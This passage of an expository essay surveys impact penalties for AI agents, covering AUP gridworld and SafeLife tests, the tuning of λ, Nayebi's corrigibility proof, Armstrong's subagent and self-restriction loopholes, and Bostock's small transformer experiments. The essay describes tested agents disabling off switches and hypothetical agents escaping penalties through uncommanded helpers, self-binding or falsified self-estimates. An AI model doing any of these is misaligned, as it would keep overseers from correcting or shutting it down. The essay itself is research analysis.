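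A single reward for staying switched on works fairly well for limiting the agent's power, but poorly for preventing side effects such as broken vases. A robot that breaks a vase is no less able to stay switched on, so the penalty would not discourage it from breaking the vase. To prevent ordinary side effects, a designer still has to choose rewards, or at least a description of the world, in which those side effects show up.

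Penalizing changes in the system's abilities can also miss damage that comparing forecasts would catch. Aiming a hurricane at a port scored 0.89 when the penalty compared forecasts, but the attainable-utility penalty is close to zero if the hurricane leaves the system's own abilities as they were. Turner argues that a system with no use for power will rarely have a reason to do such a thing, but this is a claim about the system's motives, not the size of the damage.

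### Five small levels

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 on five gridworlds with a few dozen states each. In three, the agent had to reach a goal without, respectively, pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person or disabling its off switch. The fourth was the test with the vase on the conveyor belt. In the fifth, the agent had to leave alone a pallet moving towards a person. The researchers generated 30 auxiliary rewards, each by giving every state a random value between 0 and 1.

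An AUP agent with a perfect model of each level, planning nine steps ahead, behaved well in all five levels. An agent without a penalty pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into the person and disabled the switch. Relative reachability, with an inaction baseline and no penalty for gains, failed the levels with the off switch and the vase. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every level if it used AUP's baseline and penalized gains, so the comparison supports those two choices more than it supports the use of random rewards.

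A version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without a model, failed the off-switch test. The switch would end the run after two steps unless the agent disabled it. The agent compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still do so. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on and the γ of 0.996 used in the tests, this comparison gives a change of 1, whereas comparing disabling the switch with being shut down gives 250. The planning agent avoided this mistake because it looked far enough ahead to see the shutdown.

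The scaling also limited how large λ could be. Reaching the goal ended the run and reduced every auxiliary reward to zero, so the agent gained 1 point but received a penalty of exactly λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal.

In the crate level, five random rewards were enough to keep the crate out of the corner. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal goes along with the ability to achieve others. But the result is weak evidence about air molecules, because in a world with a few dozen states, any reward that gives each state its own value will depend on where the crate is.

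### A larger and more chaotic test

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a harder test. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells. Small disturbances can spread, and a level has billions of possible states. The paper noted that measures such as AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

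*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife. The agents earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The levels also contained green patterns that the task reward ignored. The paper measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent, a score the agents never received.

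The agent had a single auxiliary reward. It first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could earn that reward. For the last 3.9 million steps of the standard schedule, it trained on the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent used the same learning method without a penalty.

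| Task | Task reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | slightly higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | about the same | about 75% |
| Build patterns, many green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |

Another agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from the start of the level. In the three tasks where little changed on its own, this penalty worked well against side effects. It beat AUP in two of them, although the agent earned less task reward. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. AUP did best on that task, which supports measuring the agent's abilities when the world changes on its own.

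AUP sometimes increased performance, although Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce it. Turner and colleagues suspected that the penalty was helping the agent learn the task, though they had not designed it to. They also could not explain why four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, since the smaller gridworlds had suggested the opposite. When they replaced the learned reward with a random function of the image, side effects fell by 48% in the task with random new cells but only slightly in the others. Raising λ far enough made the agent stop moving.

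The researchers tested the agents mainly on the levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time, and side effects tended to increase with more levels. The agents were small networks that trained in about eight hours on one graphics card, and they could not search for ways around the penalty as a strong optimizer would. Turner and colleagues warned developers against relying blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

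### A redesign for very capable agents

Turner's 2020 redesign of AUP assumed an agent that could find the best plan for any reward. It made four changes to a version of AUP whose only auxiliary reward was for staying switched on.

Turner first replaced the auxiliary reward with the agent's own task reward, which removed a loophole. If the auxiliary reward is for time switched on, the agent could build a machine that watches it and holds it back whenever it tries to maximize that time. It could then become far more powerful in every other way while its measured ability to stay on remained the same. An agent seeks power to earn more task reward, so the penalty now covers the ability it wants, and the agent cannot improve that ability without the measurement showing it.

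Once the formula includes the task reward, however, it penalizes the agent for ordinary success, because each point the agent earns counts as part of its attainable utility. Turner next left out the reward from the present step and compared only what the agent can expect to earn afterwards. The AI researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if taking the immediate reward is safe.

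Next he changed the scale. The original formula divides by what the agent could achieve after doing nothing for a step, so the more powerful the agent already is, the smaller the penalty for gaining more. Turner divided instead by what the agent loses by doing nothing for a step. Finally, he stopped penalizing losses, since an agent that deliberately passes up power should not have to pay for it. The new penalty is

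λ · max(V(after a) − V(after ∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

V(s) is the most task reward the agent could expect from now on, and V(after a) is the most it could expect from the next step on if it takes action a. Suppose a paperclip maker could expect 100 paperclips if it acquires a second factory now, and 98 if it idles for a step. The factory would produce nothing during this step. The penalty for acquiring it is λ · (100 − 98)/(100 − 98), or the full λ. Making one paperclip with the existing machine earns one point now and leaves 98 to come, the same as idling, so the penalty is zero. Under the old scale, the penalty for acquiring the factory would have been only λ · 2/98, or about 0.02λ.

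In theory, the redesign also addresses Filan's hurricane problem. Hurricanes that stopped the industrial nations' emissions would increase the system's ability to earn future task reward, so sending them incurs a penalty even though the formula has no term for cities or people.

Turner tested the redesign on the off-switch level. With the original penalty, the learning agent disabled the switch when λ was 1 or less, and at higher values it would not finish a level. With the new penalty, it disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, and the penalty no longer applied to finishing. The test covered only one small level. Stuart Armstrong soon objected that an agent could escape the penalty by restricting its own future actions.

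### Lowering the penalty a little at a time

The designer still has to choose λ. Turner proposed starting λ very high and lowering it gradually. Armstrong and Levinstein feared that this procedure might skip the safe range, and Turner worked out when it would not.

Suppose the agent has a reasonable plan that earns 5 points with 1 unit of impact, and a catastrophic plan that earns 10 points with 10 units. The reasonable plan beats doing nothing once λ falls below 5. The catastrophic plan beats the reasonable one only when λ falls below about 0.56. A designer who lowers λ in small steps will therefore see useful behaviour long before the agent prefers the catastrophic plan.

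If the catastrophic plan has only 1.5 units of impact, it beats doing nothing as soon as λ falls below about 6.7. The reasonable plan is still worse than doing nothing at that point, so the first plan the agent carries out is the catastrophic one. Saturation is the extreme case, where both plans have the same measured impact.

Turner's theorem requires catastrophes to have much more impact than reasonable plans, for example ten times as much. It also requires the reasonable plan to earn a fair share of the available reward. If that plan earned only half a point with 1 unit of impact, it would beat doing nothing only once λ fell below 0.5, but the catastrophic plan, with 10 units, would already do so below 1. The designer still has to start with λ high enough and lower it slowly enough, because the theorem establishes only that a safe range exists.

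The condition has to hold for every plan the agent could find, so one catastrophic plan with a low measured impact is enough to violate it. In discussions of AUP, one critic guessed that in practice any penalty strong enough to prevent catastrophe would also prevent most interesting plans. Neither side had evidence from a capable system.

### Reward is not the same as a goal

Turner later added a warning to the redesign. His argument had treated the reward function as the agent's goal, and he came to regard this as a serious misunderstanding of how AI works. In reinforcement learning, reward changes the system during training by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. The trained system may have a different goal, or no goal as definite as that.

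If training does not produce an agent that maximizes its reward, both the argument for danger and the proposed protection are weaker. A flawed reward would not necessarily produce an agent that seeks power, and adding an impact penalty would not necessarily produce one that weighs impact against success. An agent trained with the penalty might learn to avoid green cells in SafeLife without becoming generally reluctant to gain power. The guarantee about lowering λ also requires an agent that chooses the plan with the highest total reward after the penalty.

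The warning matters less for a system that calculates the penalty at run time and uses it to choose between plans, as the planning agent did in the 2019 gridworlds. The formula determines how such a system acts, as long as its search and its model of the world are accurate.

### A proof that includes an impact term

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes the most ambitious recent use of the idea. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi gives the agent five separate utilities and combines them with decreasing weights α₁ to α₅. In order of weight, the utilities reward the agent for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task.

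The proof starts with a one-round game in which the agent can act immediately, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. Neither the agent nor the person sees the whole situation. Nayebi assumes that the task reward is bounded and that the weights are far enough apart that, for example, the smallest impact that counts outweighs the largest possible difference in task reward. Under these assumptions, an agent that maximizes the weighted sum always waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone, sends only true messages and keeps its impact penalty at zero, and it pursues its task only within those limits.

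With this ordering, designers no longer have to choose an exchange rate between impact and task reward, but they lose the flexibility that λ provided. If one of the auxiliary utilities depends on unbroken eggs, the ordering rules out breaking them to make an omelette, however valuable the omelette is.

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, to agents that create other agents with the same values, and to utilities that the agent has learned imperfectly. The theorem limits the probability that the agent will ever act without approval, lie or take an irreversible step. If people also reliably switch the agent off when its plan is worse than shutdown, and some further conditions hold, the agent is certain to do them no harm on average.

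Over many rounds, the theorem's conditions can hold only if γ, the weight of each round relative to the one before, is below 1/9. The safety margin for the impact term is at most its own weight, α₄, and must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by the limit on task reward. That sum is more than 4α₄ because the three terms above the impact term have larger weights. Increasing the weights doesn't help, since the required margin grows with them. An agent with γ below 1/9 gives almost no weight to anything more than a step or two away, whereas the 2019 gridworlds used 0.996. The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.1, five rounds multiply the error in the agent's learning and planning by 11,111, before the theorem's other factors.

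Nayebi also considers an agent that someone has hacked. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate the safety conditions, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. But it is feasible to check whether an agent violates the conditions within a limited number of steps.

The impact term itself is simpler than in Turner's work. It takes a set of auxiliary utilities and compares their expected values before and after the agent's action:

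impact = the average, over all auxiliary utilities u, of |expected u before − expected u after|

One of these utilities might be 1 if the off switch works and 0 if not. The others need not measure what the agent could achieve if it tried its best. Nayebi leaves the choice of utilities open because the proof does not depend on it. The theorem therefore shows that the agent will prioritize a low impact score over its task, but not that a low score means little harm. If none of the auxiliary utilities depended on the vase, the agent could break it with approval and incur no penalty.

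## A robot that builds a second robot

An attainable-utility penalty covers what one agent could achieve if it tried its best. In February 2020 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that if the agent builds a machine and does not command it, the penalty does not count the machine's abilities as the agent's own. Together the two may be able to do a great deal while the agent's measured ability stays the same.

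Armstrong's first example, in a post called *Appendix*, has a robot that must walk down a long corridor to press a button. Alcoves along the way contain devices that would let it teleport anywhere, which represents great power. The penalty makes the robot zigzag so that it always stays two moves from the nearest device. But if the robot can build a helper, the helper walks into an alcove, gains the power to teleport and presses the button. The robot incurs no penalty. Turner replied that the formal measure of the agent's power no longer matched its actual power, and called this the main open challenge in impact measurement.

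### Two buttons

A later post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, makes the gap easy to calculate. A robot, here called the builder, stands on a grid with a blue button and a red one. Its task is to get the blue button pressed, which earns 1 point. The red button matters only for the auxiliary reward, which is 1 point the first time any robot steps on it. Each turn of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so a robot that is d moves from the red button has an attainable utility of γ^d.

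Suppose γ is 0.9. The builder starts eight moves from the red button, so its measured ability is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. With an inaction baseline, it is penalized whenever its ability rises above that level. The short route to the blue button takes nine moves but passes right beside the red one, where the builder's ability would be 0.9. If λ is high, the builder takes a 28-move route instead, and the delay cuts the value of its task reward from 0.39 to 0.05.

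Now suppose the builder assembles a helper that walks to the blue button by the short route and takes no orders. The builder stays where it is. The table shows the moment when the walking robot is one move from the red button.

| | Builder walks | Helper walks |
|---|---|---|
| What the builder could achieve | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| What all the robots could achieve together | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gain that the penalty counts | 0.47 | 0 |

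If assembling the helper took 5 turns, the task reward would be worth about 0.23, more than four times what the builder could get by the winding route. Building is the better option whenever it takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty of its own. Armstrong shows that this is possible on the grid. For the real world, he argues only that nobody has proved it impossible and that a very capable agent would have many ways to try.

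The gap depends on the builder giving up control of the helper. If the helper obeyed shouted orders, the builder could get the red button pressed in one turn, so the builder's measured ability would be 0.9 and the penalty would apply. The penalty is meant as a safety measure, yet it gives an agent a reason to make machines that it cannot command.

The helper must still avoid pressing the red button, however. If the button lay on the short route, a helper taking that route would step on it, and the builder could earn the auxiliary reward just by waiting. The builder's measured ability would climb from 0.43 to 1 as the helper approached, and the penalties over those turns would add up to about 2.25 before being multiplied by λ. The helper may still put itself in a position to press the button. Likewise, in the corridor example, it may learn to teleport as long as it does not use this ability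 to collect the auxiliary reward.

### Restricting oneself

An agent can do something similar without a helper. Its attainable utility is the most it could get from the options open to it, so it can lower that number by removing some of them. If the builder made itself unable to turn while walking, it could take the short route alone. It would pass the red button unable to step onto it, so its measured ability would never rise.

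Armstrong compares this to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Odysseus gave up the options that would have killed him, but an agent under an impact penalty would give up whichever options the penalty counts, and those may not be the dangerous ones.

People bind themselves to a plan when they expect not to stick to it later. The last two posts in Armstrong's collection *Subagents and impact measures* are about this problem, called time-inconsistency, in impact penalties.

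### Why losses are harder to hide than gains

The objection works much better against penalties for gaining ability than against penalties for losing it. The reason is an inequality:

ability of the pair ≥ measured ability of the builder

The measured value is the most the builder can achieve when the helper's behaviour is held fixed. The pair can do at least as well, and perhaps better, because it could always choose that same behaviour for the helper.

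If the builder's measured ability has not fallen below the baseline, neither has the pair's. A low penalty on losses for the builder therefore guarantees a low one for the pair, because that penalty shrinks as ability grows. The inequality gives no such guarantee for a penalty on gains, which grows with ability. In the table above, the builder's gain is 0 and the pair's is 0.47.

Armstrong illustrates the loss penalty with a robot that has only one set of legs and stands 15 moves from the red button. Its ability is 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. If it gives its legs to an independent helper that never presses the button, its own ability falls to 0 and it is penalized for the whole loss. It can avoid the penalty by keeping command of the helper, because it could still order the helper onto the button. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes a similar incentive.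 Where resources are scarce and the future is uncertain, a penalty that preserves an agent's flexibility should lead it to build only machines that it can easily stop or redirect. The paper does not prove this, and it calls the mathematics of safe sub-agent creation largely open.

AUP penalizes both gains and losses, so the pair has to keep its options without visibly using them. Armstrong's analogy is a penalty on changes in how much cash someone could have in hand. That person could spend the cash and keep a bank card. Armstrong's summary tables also cover the measure that compares a long list of coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Put together, they give these results for an agent that can build a helper:

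| What the penalty covers | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in listed features of the world | survives | defeated |
| Losses of the agent's ability | survives | defeated |
| Gains in the agent's ability | mostly defeated | defeated |

Under the inaction baseline, the feature list still works because it penalizes a change in air pressure no matter who caused it. Relative reachability also still works there because it penalizes only losses. AUP keeps its protection against losses but loses most of its protection against gains, which *Conservative Agency* included to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. Armstrong thought it would have been better to keep the protection against gains and lose the other, though he was surprised that even half of AUP still worked.

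Even the surviving penalties can weaken indirectly. Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful agent can take drastic actions and still keep its ability to reach other states. A robot that owns a glass workshop can break a vase and lose almost no reachability, because it could make an identical one. If a helper lets the robot gain the workshop without a penalty, the robot can then break many vases with almost no penalty under a measure that counts only losses.

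### Krakovna's reply: compare longer futures

Under the stepwise baseline, every measure in the table fails for the same reason. The penalty compares the builder's action at each step with doing nothing. Once the helper is running, the builder does nothing, so there is no difference to measure and the penalty is zero whatever the helper does. Only the steps that lead up to the helper's creation can be penalized.

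Krakovna replied in the discussion under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that nobody should use the stepwise baseline in this form, because it misses all delayed effects, with or without a helper. The proper version compares longer futures, as in the example of the vase on the conveyor belt. When the robot creates the helper, only one of the two forecasts includes a helper moving around. The designer can choose auxiliary rewards that respond to this difference, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the helper existed. Creating the helper then incurs a penalty.

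Armstrong objected that this requires a definition of a sub-agent, which he considered an unsolved and perhaps unsolvable problem. Krakovna replied that the designer only has to identify the starting state. That seems right for a grid where nothing else moves. But a world with weather and other people leaves its starting state within a moment, whether or not anyone builds a helper, so this reward would no longer distinguish the two forecasts and the designer would need other rewards that do.

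Armstrong's other objection was that penalizing the building of a helper is not enough unless the penalty is larger than the one for ordinary work. Suppose a task earns 10 points, doing it directly has 3 units of impact, and building a helper has 1. If each unit of impact is penalized by λ = 2 points, direct work nets 4 points and building the helper nets 8. Direct work is worthwhile only when λ is below about 3.3, and building the helper scores higher at every positive λ in that range.

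Krakovna accepted that the comparison matters and gave a reason why using the helper might incur a smaller penalty. On a winding road, a driver with the stepwise baseline and longer forecasts can be penalized at every turn of the wheel, because doing nothing would send the car off the road. An agent that hands the driving to a helper is penalized only once, at the start. She regarded this as a general fault in the longer forecasts that needed fixing.

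Armstrong then looked for a way around the longer forecasts. Each forecast depends on an assumption about how the builder will behave after the present step. If the builder will never behave that way, a helper could be harmless in the forecast but still be unrestrained in practice. Armstrong had found the same flaw in his own asteroid proposal. But if the forecast is based on the builder doing nothing, and the builder does nothing, the forecast is correct. Armstrong accepts in his summary that the helper is never completely free in this case, and that the longer comparison then amounts to an inaction baseline that starts when the helper starts.

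The right-hand column of the table therefore underrates the version that Krakovna defended, which goes with the inaction baseline. Her reply works for the feature list and the penalty on losses, but not for the penalty on gains, because the helper can still acquire abilities as long as it does not use them to earn the auxiliary rewards.

### Turner's reply: use the agent's own reward

Turner's redesign of AUP replaced the auxiliary rewards with the task reward. He supported it with another inequality:

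attainable task reward ≥ attainable penalized reward

This holds in every state, because the penalized reward is the task reward minus a penalty that is never negative. If the agent's attainable task reward stays low, its attainable penalized reward stays low too. A helper that restrained the builder to keep the builder's penalty at zero would also limit the reward the builder was seeking, and Turner asked why an agent would build such a helper.

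The inequality is correct, but it only sets an upper bound, which may be high from the start for a capable agent. Suppose a modest plan earns 10 points, and the agent could earn 100 by taking over many factories. Its attainable task reward is already 100 before it has taken over anything. The penalty itself, which compares acting with doing nothing for a single step, has to keep the agent to the modest plan.

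Armstrong objected to that comparison, developing a point by a commenter called Ofer. The agent might arrange its work on a helper so that it can expect the same number of points whether it continues or pauses for a turn. If that number is 95, the difference is zero and so is the penalty, even though 95 is far more than the modest plan would earn. Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing and incurs no further penalty.

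Turner included the objection in his write-up of the redesign. He thought the fault lay in how the formula measured inaction, and noted that earlier problems that seemed fatal to AUP had turned out to be fixable. That this one had not been fixed was some evidence, though not strong evidence, to him that it was harder. He basically agreed with Armstrong's more general diagnosis, that an agent can undermine AUP if it can restrict its own future actions, and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive to do so.

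Krakovna did not endorse the redesign, partly because it cannot prevent ordinary side effects. Turner agreed that it was unsuitable for that and said he was trying to stop very capable systems from seeking power. Krakovna was not convinced that such systems would do most of their damage by seeking power. She imagined an AI that earns reward for designing viruses in a laboratory. The AI would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, because they would make it better at the task, but not if a virus escaped and caused a pandemic that did not help it design more viruses.

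### What counts as a second agent

The obvious repair is to measure the two robots' combined ability. A designer would then have to say which things are agents and what each of them could do. Armstrong's counterexample is a boulder that the builder sets rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, because physics determines its path. Physics also determines the path of a robot with a fixed program, so the designer needs a principle for counting what the robot could have done but not what the boulder could have done.

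The line is harder to draw when people are involved. Naiff and Goel observe that an agent could persuade a human to do the work instead of building anything. A measure that counted the abilities of everyone the agent influences would penalize the agent for teaching a child to read. One commenter on Armstrong's post compared the problem to asking who is responsible when a couple's young son breaks a vase, which depends on his age, among other things. Turner thought that responsibility was a distraction and that measuring impact was conceptually simple.

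Turner's own example had a similar difficulty. An owner can tell a factory manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity, and Turner thought an AI could follow the same idea. Rohin Shah asked whether the manager could repair broken machines, make people work longer hours or switch to steel with fewer defects. Turner called these good questions and put off a full answer. Armstrong hoped someone could make AUP work for superintelligent systems but expected it to fail.

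Later proofs about safe agents have mostly assumed the definition that Armstrong doubted. In Nayebi's model, creating an agent is a separate, labelled action, and any agent created this way inherits its creator's values. A robot that assembled a helper with ordinary arm movements would not be using that action. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes how to alter an AI's goal so that the AI has no incentive to resist changes to that goal. To extend this property to any agents the AI creates, Hudson first assumes a known set of actions that create agents lacking the property. Hudson rejects such lists for the AI's own behaviour, because an AI may find a way to block a shutdown signal that people did not anticipate. It might also find ways to create agents that are not on the list.

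## Small transformers scored for optimization and for impact

In the SafeLife tests, Turner and colleagues measured side effects and task reward, but not how far the agents narrowed the range of possible futures. An experiment from spring 2024 measured both impact and optimization in the same systems. It is part of *Independent AI Research*, a series of posts that Bostock began in 2021. The systems were transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, but they were tiny and only continued a sequence of numbers.

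### Entropy and KL divergence

Bostock's two scores come from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is:

H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The sum runs over every possible outcome x, and p(x) is the probability of x. The entropy is in nats when the logarithm is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of ln 8, which is 2.08 nats or 3 bits. Four equally likely outcomes have 1.39 nats, and an outcome that is certain has zero entropy.

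KL divergence, the measure of disturbance in Garrabrant's proposal, has this formula:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

Here p is the default distribution and q is the distribution when the system acts. The result is zero when the two match and positive otherwise.

Bostock's optimization score is the entropy of the default outcome distribution minus the entropy of the distribution with the system acting. The impact score is the KL divergence between the two distributions. If all outcomes are equally likely by default, the scores are equal, so a system that narrows eight outcomes to four gets 0.69 nats on both.

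The optimization and impact scores differ when the default outcomes are not equally likely. Suppose a door is open 90% of the time by default, and a system keeps it closed 90% of the time instead. The door is exactly as predictable as before, so the optimization score is zero, but the impact is 1.76 nats. If the system makes the door open or closed with equal probability, the optimization score is −0.37 and the impact is 0.51. The system clearly steers the door in the first case, but the optimization score misses this. It measures the drop in entropy, which detects a narrowing of outcomes but not the replacement of one predictable outcome with another.

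### A sequence that the model can steer

Each number in the sequence is calculated from the previous sixteen by adding 1 to each, multiplying the results, taking the remainder after dividing by 17, and then taking the remainder of that after dividing by 8. In every second position the rule also adds 8, so the numbers alternate between the ranges 0 to 7 and 8 to 15. Two per cent of the time, a random number from the right range replaces the calculated one.

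Each model first learned to predict the next number from the previous twenty. In the second stage, which used reinforcement learning, the model wrote the numbers in the upper range itself and the rule produced the number after each. Bostock reinforced the model's choice whenever that following number was in a target set. There were three tasks:

- {0, 4}, which chance alone would hit about 25% of the time
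- {0, 2, 4, 6}, about 50%
- {0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6}, about 75%

A model cannot do well by always writing the same number, because it has to work out something about the earlier numbers and choose accordingly. For example, writing 8 contributes a factor of 9. If the product of the other fifteen factors leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 17, multiplying by 9 gives 27, which leaves 10 after division by 17 and then 2 after division by 8, a hit on the second task. If the other factors leave a remainder of 1 instead, the same 8 leads to a final result of 1, which is a miss.

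In the default future used for comparison, the model still acts but no longer responds to what came before. To construct it, Bostock took the number a model had written in response to one sequence, attached it to the other sequences too, and let the rule run. Bostock averaged the entropy over many such fixed responses, using 200 sequences at a time and repeating the calculation ten times.

This baseline excludes habits from the scores. A model that wrote 13 every time would score zero on both measures, even if 13 produced hits unusually often, because its choice would be the same in both futures. Bostock notes that other baselines are possible, such as a special "do nothing" number, a random number, or the same model before reinforcement learning. Each would give different scores for the same behaviour.

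The gap between responsive and unresponsive control also has a known limit. Touchette and Lloyd (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, showed that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system can lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without that information. An AI that decided twenty evenly matched elections through its choice of breakfasts would therefore need to learn at least 20 bits about the voters. This constraint is very loose, since three characters of ordinary computer text take up 24 bits.

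### What the models scored

Bostock trained five models at each of four sizes, from 18,000 to 402,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The models did much better than chance on all three tasks. Larger models succeeded more often and scored higher on optimization.

A model's success rate predicted its optimization score well. Bostock's prediction assumes that all outcomes are equally likely by default, and that the model has no preference among the hits or among the misses. The score should then be

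p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

where p is the model's success rate and p₀ is the rate by chance. Most models landed close to this value. In theory none should have fallen below it, but some did. Bostock blames measurement error and the assumption of an even default, which is unlikely to hold exactly.

A score well above the prediction means that a model is steering towards something narrower than its task. Bostock imagines a model on the third task that produces a 2 in 85% of cases and a 3 in the rest. Its 85% success rate should require only 0.03 nats, but it would score 1.66 because its outcomes are so narrow.

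This let Bostock work out which task a model had trained on. Models trained to produce 0 or 4 also did well on the task that accepts 0, 2, 4 or 6, sometimes better than models of similar size trained on that task. For example, a model that produces 0 or 4 three-quarters of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other outputs would succeed on the wider task in 83% of cases. That success rate implies 0.24 nats of optimization, but the model exerts 0.55. Only the models trained on the wider task had optimization scores that matched their success on it.

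This is a promising check for a hidden goal, and it needed no access to the network's internals. But it did need a list of every possible outcome and a set of candidate goals to compare. Both were easy to supply here because there were only eight outcomes and three goals.

The same formula gives the least impact a model could have at a given success rate, provided p₀ is the success rate in the comparison future. Larger models had more total impact but came closer to this minimum. The minimum was rather low because the models succeeded fairly often even when they were not responding. Bostock thinks they had learned statistical patterns, such as favoring numbers that tend to be followed by hits. Comparing actual impact with the minimum separated the tasks less clearly than optimization did, and the models from the third task had to be left out because they performed too poorly to have a minimum.

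Bostock later described the general pattern: optimization mostly tracks reward, while a trained model typically has more impact than its reward strictly requires, as one would expect if nothing in training discourages the excess. Nobody trained these models with an impact penalty, so the experiment measured impact but did not test whether it could be restrained. The models also made one move at a time and had no way to plan, so they could not have looked for a loophole in either score.

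#### When the models scored themselves

Bostock also had the models estimate their own scores, by replacing the rule with each model's own predictions of the next number. (To keep the models able to predict, the second stage had included a little extra training on prediction, without which that skill quickly collapsed.)

On the easiest task, the models' estimates of their own optimization were about right, but the narrower the target, the more they underestimated it. Bostock suspects that ordinary bias explains this. A model that steers strongly would be trained mostly on hits during the extra training, so it would learn to predict hits after any sequence, including those where it is not responding. It would then underestimate the difference between the two futures. The models' estimates of their own impact were even less accurate.

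Naiff and Goel worried that a system might falsify its estimate to escape a penalty. These models faced no penalty, but they still erred in the dangerous direction, underestimating the strongest steering the most. Bostock's self-described wild guess is that systems with an explicit model of the world would be less biased, but that adding an impact penalty might bring the bias back.

Bostock acknowledges other weaknesses. The largest models showed signs of overfitting, or partly memorizing their training data. The minimum impact exists only for tasks that a system either completes or fails. Bostock also had little experience with machine learning and no specific plans to try larger systems.

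### Nearby experiments on larger models

No later experiment seems to have calculated both scores for the same models. The closest is *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching an existing model a new task. In supervised tuning, the model copies supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, it tries its own answers and earns reward for correct ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can.

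Reinforcement learning and supervised tuning could reach similar success on the new task, but reinforcement learning did much less damage to the model's other skills. The KL divergence between the new and old models' answers on the new task predicted the damage, accounting for 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition task and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the original model, whereas supervised tuning could end up far away. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the successful set of answers closest to the original model's and trained a model to copy it. That model forgot even less than the ones trained by reinforcement learning.

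So systems thousands of times larger than Bostock's can also succeed equally well with very different amounts of change. But this divergence compares the models' text rather than its effects on the world, so a model that harmlessly reworded all its answers would score high.

A theorem in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) may help explain why Bostock's models stayed fairly near the minimum. Training a system to imitate its own successes gives the greatest improvement possible within a certain distance of its old behaviour. The data determine that distance, which is measured by a relative of KL divergence. Bostock reinforced only successes, because discouraging failures even slightly made the models worse at everything. The theorem fits Bostock's training only loosely, since that training ran for many rounds and mixed in other data.

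Other work measures only one of the two. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models fully use their abilities in pursuit of a goal, and finds that most do not. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates how much information an agent's actions carry about what happens next, which is closer to general influence than to steering towards a target.

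### The least impact that success requires

Bostock's minimum holds for any system and any target. Raising the probability of success from p₀ to p requires a KL divergence of at least

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

Going from 0.25 to 0.75 gives 0.75 × ln 3 + 0.25 × ln(1/3), which is 0.55 nats or 0.79 bits. The impact must be at least this large. For a goal that a system either achieves or misses, this is also the amount of optimization under Garrabrant's proposal, and any impact beyond it is wasted.

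The formula distinguishes only success from failure, but using a full description of the world cannot give a lower divergence. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) uses a general rule called the data-processing inequality, which states that transforming data, for example by merging outcomes, cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Grouping detailed outcomes into success and failure is one such transformation, so it cannot increase the divergence.

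The full divergence in fact splits into three parts:

full KL = floor + p × (KL among the successes) + (1 − p) × (KL among the failures)

The last two terms compare how the system and the default spread their probability within each group, and neither can be negative. Suppose the target is {0, 4} and the default picks among eight equally likely numbers. If a system raises success to 75% and divides it evenly between 0 and 4, its impact is 0.55 nats, which is the floor. If all its successes are 0, the second term adds 0.75 × ln 2 = 0.52, raising the impact to 1.07 nats. A system reaches the floor only if it makes every success more likely by the same factor and every failure less likely by the same factor.

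This gives some support to impact penalties. Within the chosen forecast, a system cannot raise the chance of an unlikely outcome without a measurable impact, whatever method it uses. Adding features to the forecast can increase the measured impact but cannot reduce it.

### From success to harm

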